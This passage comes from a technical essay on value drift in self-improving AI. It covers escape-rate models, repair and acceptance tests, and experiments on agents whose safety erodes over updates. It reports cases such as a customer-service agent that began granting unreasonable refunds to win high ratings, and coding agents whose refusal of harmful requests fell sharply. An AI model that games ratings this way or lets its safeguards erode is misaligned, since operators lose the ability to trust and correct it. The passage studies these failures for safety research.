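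Goertzel doesn't expect this to hold in every interval. The environment keeps randomly disturbing the goals, so the changes would shrink to a small, steady size instead of vanishing. Small random steps can still add up to a large change, as on the flat valley floors described earlier. The metagoal compares the new goals with the previous ones, so it slows the drift but doesn't pull the system back to where it started.

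Goertzel also argues that the metagoal would make systems with different starting states converge on average, but this does not follow. If one agent always wants to collect books and another always wants to burn them, both have perfectly stable goals, yet their goals never become more alike. For the same reason, if a disturbance turned an agent from collecting books to burning them, the agent could satisfy the metagoal by continuing to want to burn them.

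Goertzel presents these arguments as sketches rather than rigorous proofs, and lists ways they could fail. Rare extreme events could outweigh ordinary stability, the system could have several stable sets of goals and jump between them, and later self-modifications could gradually work around the metagoal. Goertzel also proposes metagoals that only limit how fast the goals change. This gives people more time to notice a change, but does not limit the total change.

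In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel says that a system truly possesses a goal if its ordinary thinking, memory and self-repair would rebuild the goal after damage and restore its influence over behaviour. An AI that follows a goal in its prompt does not possess it in this sense, because it would stop pursuing the goal if someone deleted the sentence that states it. A person's honesty fits the definition because it is spread across habits, memories and relationships, and deleting any one of them would leave the rest.

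Goertzel uses a Lyapunov function to score how far a system is from securely possessing its goal. Ordinary operation has to lower the score, and damage may raise it only in proportion to the amount of damage. According to a theorem in the technical paper accompanying the essay, if repair between changes always lowers the score by more than the next change and any accompanying damage raise it, the total drift stays below a fixed limit forever. If repair falls short, the system can lose its values after finitely many changes that each look harmless.

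More repair time between changes therefore makes larger changes safe. In the example with $a = 0.2$, one repair step between changes keeps the score at or below 0.2 if each change adds at most 0.04. With five repair steps, each change could add up to 0.13.

Goertzel also concludes that a system needs both repair and an acceptance test. The test stops bad deliberate changes, but not forgetting or corruption that bypasses it. Repair deals with gradual damage, but a single approved change could be too large to recover from. An attacker could also deprive the repair process of computing resources without changing the goal, so Goertzel recommends reserving a minimum amount for it.

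These theorems show what would follow if a system met their conditions. Goertzel had planned experiments to test whether any real system does, but had not yet run them. The plan is to copy an agent into a sandbox, damage it by deleting its stated goal, erasing related memories or cutting the links between the goal and its actions, and then record how long it takes to recover. The results should predict how the agent recovers from other kinds of damage that the researchers held back. Even a successful prediction would not show how large the damage could be in real use, which determines whether the ceiling holds. Repair could also undo a legitimate correction, a problem discussed later with the model's limits.

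### Redundant copies

Computers already repair stored data by keeping redundant copies. If a system keeps three copies of a file and each has an independent 0.01 chance of corruption per round, a majority vote fails only when at least two are corrupted. This has probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

If the system then overwrites the bad copy, the next round starts with three good ones.

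The escape rate is about 33 times lower but still constant, so the system has to add copies over time to make the total risk finite. Even at the millionth round, 15 copies are enough to keep the hazard below $1/(k+1)^2$, because each extra pair of copies makes a wrong majority many times less likely. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If a shared fault corrupts all of them with probability 0.001 per round, the hazard stays at or above 0.001 however many copies the system has.

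*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether advanced AI could keep institutions and their values stable for very long periods. It relies on error correction, arguing that digital storage could preserve complex values accurately and that distributing the copies would protect them from local disasters. Institutions could then be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them.

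Error correction would solve most of the problem if an AI's goals were in a separate file that never needed to change, but a neural network has no such file, and further training is meant to change its weights. Copies of the old weights would preserve the old system but wouldn't ensure that its more capable successor shared its values. Copying the successor wouldn't help either, since every copy would contain the same mistakes from training. Redundancy is more useful for protecting a fixed reference, such as the written goals, the test cases or an earlier model used to evaluate proposed successors.

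### Acceptance tests with an error budget

An acceptance test can keep the total risk finite by becoming stricter over time. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof in Schmidhuber's original design with a statistical test of whether a proposed update improves a chosen score. They set a limit $\delta$ on the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement, and divide it among all future tests. One possible division allows test $k$ an error probability of

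$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

The nth test may be wrong with probability at most $\delta/(n(n+1))$. Over an endless series of tests, these probabilities add up to $\delta$, because all the other terms cancel. With $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.025 for the first test, about 0.00045 for the tenth and about 0.000005 for the hundredth.

The individual tests can use supermartingales too. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a fraction of their wealth, at fair odds, each time the new version and the current one attempt the same task. The gambler wins when the new version does better and loses when it does worse. If the new version is no better on average, the gambler's wealth is a supermartingale, so its chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha_k$ dollars is at most $\alpha_k$. The system accepts the update when the wealth reaches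 that amount, which is \$40 for the first test and \$2,200 for the tenth.

The theorem then follows from adding up the error probabilities. The chance that the system ever accepts an update that is not an improvement is at most $\delta$, even if earlier results influence later proposals. If the score keeps the same meaning throughout, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the score never falls. The theorem assumes that updates cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the budget remains. In terms of the transition kernel, the acceptance test must stay outside the part of the state that the system can rewrite.

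Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system that chose how finely to divide the range when approximating integrals. The system's score was the percentage of 36 integrals that it calculated accurately enough. They ran each method 2,000 times, with 40 rounds in each run.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a non-improving update | Average final score | Paired comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
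| Accept after a brief screening test | 76.50% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Also require a test with a fixed 5% error limit | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Also require a test with a shrinking error limit | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

The shrinking limit and the fixed limit both eliminated the observed errors. The shrinking limit used about 8.9 times the resources of screening, and the fixed limit used slightly fewer than the shrinking limit. With a stricter definition of accuracy, even screening alone made no errors.

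A different simulation, with many updates that had no effect, did show a difference between the two limits. The fixed limit accepted at least one non-improving update in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for the shrinking limit. Nearly all of this difference came from useless updates rather than harmful ones, and the shrinking limit also led to lower final scores because it rejected more good updates. In both simulations, the shrinking limit prevented little more harm than the fixed one. Its main advantage is a guarantee that covers every future round.

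Wu and colleagues also applied the method to an image classifier. The test accepted a retrained version that was 11.9 percentage points more accurate. It then rejected an update that had looked 0.4 points better during development but was no better on 25,000 new draws from the test images.

As the error limit shrinks, good updates become less likely to pass. In the simulation with many useless updates, Wu and colleagues calculated that an update with a real gain of 0.10 would have a 24% chance of passing at the first test, 5% at the tenth and 1% at the fortieth if each test could use at most 512 comparisons. They also proved that if each test can draw on only a limited amount of new evidence, measured by a likelihood ratio, the expected total number of accepted updates is finite, so the system would eventually stop changing.

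More evidence per test could prevent this. With another standard test that Wu and colleagues describe, about 2,400 comparisons are enough to accept a gain of 0.10 with 90% probability in the first test. By the millionth test, the number rises only to about 9,900, because it grows with the logarithm of the error limit. Smaller gains are a greater obstacle, since halving the gain quadruples the number of comparisons needed. A system close to its best possible score would have to run very large tests or give up most of its remaining improvements.

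### Limiting the proportion of bad updates

A developer who finds this too restrictive could allow some mistakes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes TRUST, a method that limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected proportion of accepted updates that make the system unacceptably worse. Each accepted update lets later tests be less strict, so the system can keep improving.

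In the TRUST experiments, agents edited their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds but left the underlying language model unchanged. The tasks were programming and two kinds of question answering, and each was run five times with each of two models. A greedy rule accepted any update with a higher validation score, and on average 45.59% of the updates it accepted brought no real improvement. With TRUST, the figure was 2.78%. TRUST also raised the final score slightly more, by 24.8 percentage points compared with 23.6.

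Gao and colleagues also tested two versions of Wu and colleagues' method. Over 900 rounds each, one version accepted no updates and the other accepted three. Both avoided bad updates, but in most settings the agents did not improve.

TRUST's guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. It limits the false evolution rate to 30%, and counts an update as unacceptable only if it lowers the true score by at least ten percentage points. If a system accepted 1,000 updates, the theorem would allow about 300 of them to do that much damage. The permitted number of bad updates grows with the number accepted, so the theorem does not keep the total risk finite and is compatible with a constant escape rate.

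Tolerating small losses also lets them add up. Ten accepted losses of nine points each would lower the score by 90 points. Wu and colleagues cite research on the same problem in medical software, where statisticians call it bio-creep. Reusing test tasks can also make bad updates look good. When Gao and colleagues removed their correction for this in one setting, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement rose from 10% to 23%.

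### From task scores to values

Both sets of experiments measured only task performance, so they do not show whether either method can preserve values. In principle, a developer could replace the task score with a score for values, such as SAHOO's Goal Drift Index, and the same mathematics would apply.

Wu and colleagues' theorem partly answers Yudkowsky's objection to statistical testing. Successive versions of a system do not have to be independent or alike, because each test can compare the current version with its proposed successor on newly drawn tasks. But those tasks have to represent the situations in which the values matter. If the successor has abilities or opportunities that the test does not cover, it could behave very differently when it uses them, and dividing the error budget more carefully would not reveal this.

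An average score or a small expected loss can also hide rare but serious failures. If an update made an agent sabotage one task in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. TRUST might accept the update because the expected loss is tolerable, and a test for improvement might accept it if the agent also became slightly better at everything else.

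Suppose one accepted update in 10,000 changes the system's values in a way that the test cannot detect. A stricter error limit does not lower this hazard, which stays at 0.0001 per accepted update, but accepting fewer updates does lower the total risk. A system that accepts 50 updates over its lifetime has a total risk of about 0.5% from this source, while one that accepts 10,000 has a risk of 63%.

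## What experiments with repeated updates show

The previous section's examples used invented hazards. Measuring real ones requires following AI systems through many successive updates. A few researchers have begun to do this, mostly with language-model agents that rewrite their own memory, instructions or weights. These experiments could show how often systems leave the value-preserving set, whether their behaviour drifts or recovers, and whether an error in one round makes errors in the next more likely.

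### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the safety of several self-improving systems as they changed. One was Absolute-Zero, in which a language model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts. They ran it for 200 training steps on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and measured safety every ten steps with a standard set of harmful requests. Safety declined even though the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline looks like drift because it built up gradually over the whole run.

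A customer-service agent failed very differently. Its weights never changed, but it stored records of past conversations, including customers' ratings, and consulted them before acting. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversation and tested the agent with ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

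This result looks more like an escape from a metastable set than any other in this section, because a chance event ended a long stable period. But a single exit gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the hazard was constant, a first failure at round 60 is compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from 0.04% to 6% per round. The hazard may also have changed as the agent's memory grew. With ten test queries, the smallest measurable change was ten percentage points, so a slow early decline could have gone unnoticed.

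Two other experiments measured safety only before and after the updates. In one, a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised lessons from its past work over three rounds, and its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In the other, a program optimised an agent's sequence of steps over 20 rounds, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues traced part of this drop to a step that compared three draft solutions and could pick a more detailed but more harmful one. Many small losses or one bad edit could produce the same drop, so neither experiment distinguishes drift from escape.

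*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports the longest chain, in which an agent using Qwen3-32B learned from harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps. Its attack success rate rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level. A change of three points in one run is too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that chance cannot explain the decline in safety. A random walk with no preferred direction has about an 18% chance of staying above its starting point for ten checks in a row. The agent also failed more than half of the safety tests at the start, so by most definitions it began outside the value-preserving set.

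Average scores can hide the difference between drift and escape. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if compliance with safety rules falls by 1% per generation, it will have fallen by 40% after 50 generations. Average compliance would follow this curve if every system became 1% less compliant in each generation (drift), or if 1% of the surviving systems failed completely in each generation while the rest stayed as they were (escape at a constant rate). After 50 generations, drift would leave every system at about 60% of its original compliance, whereas escape would leave about 60% of the systems fully intact. Researchers need records of many individual systems to tell the two apart.

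*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) argues that decline in self-evolving agents often reinforces itself once it begins. If this reinforcement starts while an agent still passes the test for its original values, the escape rate rises as the decline proceeds. If it starts only after the agent has failed the test, it makes the agent less likely to pass again but does not change the escape rate.

### Attributing a failure to self-evolution

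An agent that fails a safety test after ten updates might have failed it without them. To control for this, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) compared paired copies of a simulated personal assistant in *SEABench*. The assistant had access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 task sequences, one copy could update itself during five ordinary tasks, while its twin could not. The researchers then switched off self-modification and gave both copies five safety tests. They attributed a failure to self-modification only if the twin behaved safely and a judge model traced the failure to an earlier update.

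Across three language models, the self-evolving agents failed 316 of 720 tests (44%) in this way, and their twins failed none. The twins' zero is largely due to the design, because Das and colleagues kept only tests that the unmodified agent had passed in an initial trial, then searched for versions of the tasks that the evolved agent failed and its twin passed. They compare the search to red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures. The results show that harmful sequences exist, but 44% is not an estimate of how common they are.

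A fairer comparison uses every version of the tasks that the search tried, including those it discarded.

| Outcome | Number of tests (out of 3,435) |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the self-evolving agent failed | 514 |
| Only its twin failed | 242 |

The self-evolving agents failed 32% of these tests and the twins 24%. The difference is far too large to be chance, though it may overstate the usual effect because the search targeted such failures. An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, so one pair of runs is weak evidence. In 242 of the tests, only the twin failed.

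The harmful updates were mostly sensible responses to one task that the agent later applied to another. For example, an agent rewrote a tool to hide private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Updates to tools and skills led to failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for operating rules and 37% for memory procedures. Once such a tool exists, every later task can use it, so failures in different rounds are not independent. Das and colleagues compared whole histories of self-modification and did not remove individual updates to see which one mattered. They also tested safety only at the end of each sequence, so the results do not give a hazard for each round.

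### Drift that levels off

*SAHOO* tracked the model Qwen3-8B through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks. It used the Goal Drift Index, the earlier example of a test for the value-preserving set, to measure how far the system's output had moved from the start in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution. On average, the index rose at first and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle. It settled at around 0.35 for programming and mathematics and slightly higher for truthfulness, all below the threshold of 0.44.

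Repair would produce this pattern if it removed a fixed fraction of the drift in each round, as in the earlier model with the ceiling $b/a$, but the stopping rules could also have produced it. The experiment halted a task when its drift index crossed the threshold, so it could not show what happens beyond that point. It also halted tasks whose quality had stopped changing. The paper gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that converged, 91.5% and 27.5%, so it is hard to know how many settled. Some of the measured drift may also be improvement, because a corrected answer differs from the wrong one it replaces.

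The tasks also differed greatly. Cycles undid an earlier gain 170 times, and 117 of those reversals came from a single task that kept oscillating. A hazard averaged across all the tasks would describe neither that task nor the others.

Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) studied stated values more directly. Six commercial models wrote and repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before each conversation. In most of the 54 runs, the model could stop when it saw no further improvement, or continue for up to 20 rewrites. Stroganov let one run continue to 101. Every model expressed honesty, clarity and curiosity in most of its runs, and none adopted deception or power-seeking as a value.

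Individual values were less durable. In 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt lost every term for at least one value (honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty) that an earlier version had mentioned. Counting each first loss as an exit, the average hazard over the 636 rewrites of an existing prompt would be at least 3.5% per rewrite. Much of this is probably rewording. One run ended with the eight-word prompt "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together.", which no longer mentions helpfulness, but the model's own testing of the prompt showed no loss of ability. In other runs, terms for values disappeared and came back. A keyword-based test therefore needs a margin, or it will count harmless rewording as escapes.

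In the 101-rewrite run with GPT-4o, about 30% of the distinct words in the prompt were new after a typical rewrite. Stroganov generated answers with successive versions of the prompt and asked the model to choose the better answer without telling it which version had produced each one. In 20 comparisons, the model never consistently preferred either version when the order of the answers was reversed. The prompt kept changing, with no detectable change in the quality of the answers. Stroganov did not test whether the model still acted on its stated values.

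The runs also showed some sign of a pull towards preferred values. Final prompts from the same model shared more value vocabulary (an average overlap of 0.59) than final prompts from different models (0.48). Each model's final prompts also resembled the values it stated without any rewriting. This pull may have come from the weights, which stayed fixed throughout, so an agent that also retrained its weights might lose it. Because every run began with an empty prompt, the experiment could not show whether a model's values eventually become independent of its starting prompt, as they would in a system with a unique quasi-stationary distribution.

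In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) did vary the starting point. They gave coding agents different short value statements, such as ones favouring bold change or caution, and restored the statement at the start of each of 15 sessions. Agents with the bold values wrote better programs on average than those with the cautious ones. When the researchers let agents revise their own values, the differences in performance narrowed, possibly because the agents were converging on the same dispositions whatever values they began with. That convergence would be evidence of relaxation, but a developer who had deliberately chosen the starting values would regard it as losing them.

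### Errors that repeat from round to round

Independent errors partly cancel out over many rounds, while an error that repeats adds up. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found this kind of repeated error in models that train on their own output.

In each generation, a small language model wrote 2,100 usable texts, and Liu and Han trained a fresh copy of the original model on them to produce the next generation. The software makes random word choices using a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random draws. Liu and Han varied whether all the texts in a batch shared a seed and whether the same seeds were reused in every generation. They measured the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. This fraction started close to 1 for both models in the table, which gives its value after three generations.

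| Shared within a batch? | Reused in every generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Only the combination of sharing and reuse made the text collapse into repeated phrases. A shared seed favours the same words at the same positions in many texts. Training makes those words more probable, and when the same draws return, the words win even more often. Liu and Han describe this with a simplified equation. If a word has probability $p_g$ in generation $g$, and $x$ is its random draw, then

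$$p_{g+1} \approx p_g + \eta\,[\,w_x(p_g) - p_g\,], \qquad w_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p},$$

where $w_x(p)$ is the share of texts in which the word appears and $\eta$ is how far training moves the model towards that share. Take a word with probability 10%, a favourable draw of $x = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$. If the draw repeats, the probability rises to 25%, 50% and then 70% in three generations. If each generation has a new draw, the expected probability stays at 10%, because favourable and unfavourable draws balance on average.

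Reusing a seed therefore turns random fluctuation into drift. The simple compounding formula would fail here because it treats each round's error as independent. Repeated retraining could have other shared sources of error, such as the same flawed test or biased judge in every round. Liu and Han also found signs of the seed problem in data released from a published experiment that trained a 27-billion-parameter model. In one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times.

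Independent seeds prevented the sudden loss of diversity in all seven models where it had occurred, but all eight models in these experiments still changed. Five drifted slowly. The perplexity of their text, a standard measure of how poorly a separate language model predicts it, rose by between about a third and 100%. The other three became incoherent within three generations. One of them produced long runs of brackets and punctuation, yet its diversity score stayed near 1 because each sample was different. A developer who used that score alone to define the safe set would have recorded no exit.

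Liu and Han measured how varied the text was, rather than measuring values, and ran most combinations of model and seed rule only once. Their standard procedure restarted from the original weights in each generation, so errors could accumulate only through the text. When they instead kept training one slowly drifting model from its latest weights, its scores stayed level up to the fifth generation.

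### Reversing a change

Hysteresis means a system's present behaviour depends on its history, so undoing a change does not fully undo its effects. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) looked for hysteresis in agents with an editable description of their own character. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1-mini started with a description that called for careful, qualified answers. Tallam replaced this with one that called for quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place.

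A judge model scored the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 before the change, 7.0 after it and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

A second experiment tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten security tasks, with no judge model. It compared each response with the same model's response under the original description without added memory. After the restoration, responses were still 78% to 80% as far from the originals in meaning as before, and 92% to 95% as far in the number of changed characters.

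Tallam cautions that accumulated memory may explain these results. The memory stayed in the model's context after the restoration, and the second experiment had no condition in which the researcher both restored the description and cleared the memory. Any added text can change a model's responses, whether or not it carries the edited character forward. In the second experiment, the added memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks. It contained no record of the agent behaving decisively, though its short answers may have encouraged short responses. The large ratios in that experiment are therefore weak evidence of hysteresis. The first experiment is more informative because its memories did reward the new behaviour, but it used only one model and five tasks.

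In the Markov model, memory is part of the state, so restoring the description alone does not return the agent to its earlier state. Resetting both the description and the memory would do so if nothing else had changed. Shao and colleagues' results fit this account. In a set of hand-written test cases, agents chose unsafe actions when they had misleading memories but never when they had no memory. Milder repairs restored less of the lost safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, regaining 28% of the loss. Extra safety training after Absolute-Zero's self-training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

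Changes to weights can similarly persist after their cause is removed. Liu and Han removed the cause of the collapse in the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B model by giving each text its own seed. The fraction of unique sequences rose from 0.15 to 0.82, but 46% of the texts still opened with the phrase that had previously filled every text.

### Successive commercial models

Commercial releases also provide evidence, with each new model counting as one round. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of models from four developers. Human raters judged how harmful the responses were, and the researchers calculated how often the attacks succeeded.

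| Earlier model | Later model | Attack success, earlier | Attack success, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

Two of the four rates rose and two fell, so safety did not consistently improve or decline with each release. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. This may have been partly deliberate, since developers try to stop their models refusing harmless requests. Ford and colleagues could see only the models' responses, so they could not tell which training changes were responsible.

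These four transitions are not samples from one transition kernel. Each developer chose a new design, new data and new safety training, partly in response to the previous model's faults, competitors and new laws. The state could in principle include all of this, but it would then describe the company and its surroundings as well as the model, and no company is ever in the same situation twice. Developers also test candidates before release, so the public record omits the ones they rejected. If a company's models stayed safe for ten releases, that could be partly because its staff noticed and corrected problems, so the record would be a poor guide to what would happen if an AI system took over the retraining.

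*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so even the number of rounds can be uncertain. In its experiments, training two models on harmful medical advice made them more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but an average across all the tests would have missed the change.

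### Comparing the patterns

| Study | Length of chain | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | 200 steps | Steady drift |
| Shao and colleagues, stored conversations | 100 rounds | One sudden failure |
| *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* | Over 800 steps | Small decline without recovery |
| Das and colleagues | 5 tasks with updates | More failures, with no record of their timing |
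| *SAHOO* | Up to 20 cycles | Saturation, possibly due to stopping rules |
| Stroganov | 1 to 101 rewrites | Shared values persist while some terms come and go |
| Liu and Han, same shared seed | 3 generations in most runs | Rapid collapse |
| Liu and Han, independent seeds | 3 generations in most runs | Slow drift in five models, incoherence in three |
| Tallam | One change and its reversal | Partial recovery |
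| Ford and colleagues | One new release per developer | Two increases and two decreases in attack success |

None of these studies demonstrates a constant hazard. Drift has the most support, but mainly in systems with nothing pulling them back towards their original behaviour. The evidence for saturation is weaker, and recovery was usually incomplete when researchers reversed only part of a change. Almost any single failure is compatible with a constant hazard, including the sudden failure of the customer-service agent.

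The chains are also much shorter than the thousands or billions of rounds that the theory concerns. At an escape rate of one in 1,000 per round, a system has a 98% chance of lasting 20 rounds without escaping. Most of these experiments could therefore have missed an escape rate that would make losing the original values almost certain within 10,000 rounds.

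## Estimating an escape rate for real training

Measuring a rate below one in 1,000 would take a much larger study than any of these. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a quasi-stationary distribution or an escape rate for an AI model's values. The closest results concern other kinds of events.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, studied how small language models escape from loops in which they repeat the same phrase. The chance of leaving the loop at the next token (word fragment) is roughly $e^{-G/T}$, where $T$ is the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are, and $G$ is the gap between the model's scores for the repeated token and its best competitor. To have a fair chance of leaving within $N$ tokens, the model needs a temperature of about $G/\ln N$. With a gap of 10, that is 1.4 for 1,000 tokens and 0.7 for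 a million. The gap grew while the model stayed in the loop and then levelled off, so the chance of leaving at each token fell at first and then steadied.

There is also a figure for alignment drift, but it comes from simulation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that Lam and colleagues modelled drift as a diffusion and found that behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions between an agent and its environment. The survey gives this number only as an order of magnitude.

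### Setting up the replicas

A developer could study value loss the way a clinical trial studies time to relapse. The developer would make many replicas of one system, put each through its own series of rounds, and record the round in which each one leaves the value-preserving set.

The developer has to fix the definition of a round before starting. For a retrained model, a round might be training on 1,000 new examples from a fixed pool, followed by the usual acceptance test. If the pool changes halfway through the study, the hazards before and after may come from different processes. Every replica also needs its own random seeds and its own draw of data. Liu and Han's experiments showed how much a reused seed can distort a chain of retraining, and replicas that shared one seed could all fail, or all survive, for the same accidental reason.

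The value test must also stay the same, and it needs a rule for brief failures. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) distinguishes a model that briefly follows a malicious instruction from one whose memory has been durably hijacked. It recommends letting the system continue under neutral conditions and recording whether it recovers, how long recovery takes and whether the change returns. A developer could save each replica at its first failure, run it for ten more ordinary rounds, and count an exit only if it still fails. The paper also suggests recording what carries the change, such as the agent's memory or a generated summary, which would help the developer choose a repair.

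### From exit records to a rate

Most replicas will probably still be inside the set when the study ends. Statisticians call these runs censored, meaning that their exit times are unknown but later than the last round observed. Leaving them out would make the estimated exit time much too short. Suppose a developer runs 200 replicas for 100 rounds each, and 12 exit, at round 50 on average. That average mostly reflects when the study stopped.

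The correct estimate divides the number of exits by the number of rounds at risk, meaning all the rounds that replicas began while still inside the set:

$$\hat p = \frac{12}{188 \times 100 + 12 \times 50} = \frac{12}{19{,}400} \approx 0.00062.$$

This is the value of $p$ that makes the record most probable if the hazard is constant. It implies a mean exit time of about 1,600 rounds, 32 times the average among the replicas that exited. With only 12 exits, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.0003 to 0.0011. The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of exits. Narrowing it to about 20% either side of the estimate would take around 100 exits, or 160,000 rounds.

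The calculation also assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to its risk of exit. If engineers shut down runs that look unstable, they remove the ones most likely to exit, and the estimate comes out too low.

To see whether the hazard really is constant, the developer can plot a Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate of survival from records with unfinished runs:

$$\hat S(n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{r_k}\right),$$

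where $r_k$ is the number of replicas under observation at the start of round $k$ and $d_k$ is the number that exit in it. If 2 of 200 replicas exit in the first round, the curve falls to 99%. If the budget then runs out for 48 others and 3 of the remaining 150 exit in a later round, it falls to $0.99 \times 0.98$, or 97%. With a constant hazard, the logarithm of this curve is close to a straight line.

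Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied these methods to 84,540 runs of language-model agents. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward and end the run, or keep waiting for a larger reward at the end. The agent took the small reward in 17.6% of runs, including 6.2% at the first step. Over the other 19 steps, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step. A single rate fitted to all 20 steps would be nearly 1% per step, which is far too low for the first step and too high for the rest.

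The shape also depended on the model. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had nearly flat hazards, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 tended to fail early, and Llama-3.1-8B had both early and late peaks. Bogdanov and colleagues used a regression that lets the baseline hazard differ at every step:

$$\ln\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i\beta,$$

where $X_i$ describes the experimental conditions of run $i$. A constant hazard means that all the $\alpha_t$ are equal, and an ordinary statistical test can check this. These agents made repeated decisions within one episode, without any retraining, but the same analysis would work with rounds in place of steps.

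An early peak is also plausible for self-modification. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models rewrote agents' written skills for 30 rounds. They were more likely to lose items unlike those they would write themselves than other items. The difference was already 24 percentage points after one rewrite and reached 41 points after 30. A developer who wants the long-run rate should therefore discard the rounds before the hazard levels off.

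With few exits, it is hard to tell whether the hazard is constant. If 9 of the 12 exits in the example came in the first 50 rounds and 3 in the last 50, the hazard would seem to have fallen by two thirds, but a constant hazard produces a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. With 36 early exits and 12 late ones, that probability would be about 0.1%.

If the hazard clearly falls, the replicas may be settling, or the fragile ones may have exited first. The developer can distinguish these explanations by taking several replicas at the same age, making 100 copies of each and following every family of copies. If some families keep exiting much faster than others, the replicas have lasting differences, and a single escape rate does not describe them.

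A developer who can identify intermediate states could fit the whole transition matrix. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does this for agents carrying out tasks, using an absorbing Markov chain, which has states that it never leaves. The method checks that adding the previous state does not improve predictions and that the fitted chain reproduces the observed finishing times. If either check fails, the paper recommends dividing the records into segments before pooling them. On seven sets of controlled traces, the predicted reliability curves came within 5.3 percentage points of the held-out data.

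That method would handle rare exits poorly because it adds one imaginary transition of every kind to the counts to avoid probabilities of zero. In a chain with two states inside the set, 1,000 transitions from one of them with no exits would give an estimated exit probability of 1/1,004, or about 0.001. That is higher than the 0.0006 the developer is trying to measure, and it comes entirely from the imaginary transition.

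### When no replica exits

A record without exits still sets an upper limit. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ independent rounds pass without an exit with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one exit more than 95% of the time. Showing that a rate is below 0.0006 therefore takes about 5,000 rounds without an exit.

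The table gives the cost if each round costs \$10, a figure that might suit a short fine-tuning run on a small model.

| Rate to rule out | Exit-free rounds needed | Cost at \$10 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | \$3,000 |
| 6 in 10,000 | 5,000 | \$50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | \$300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | \$30 million |

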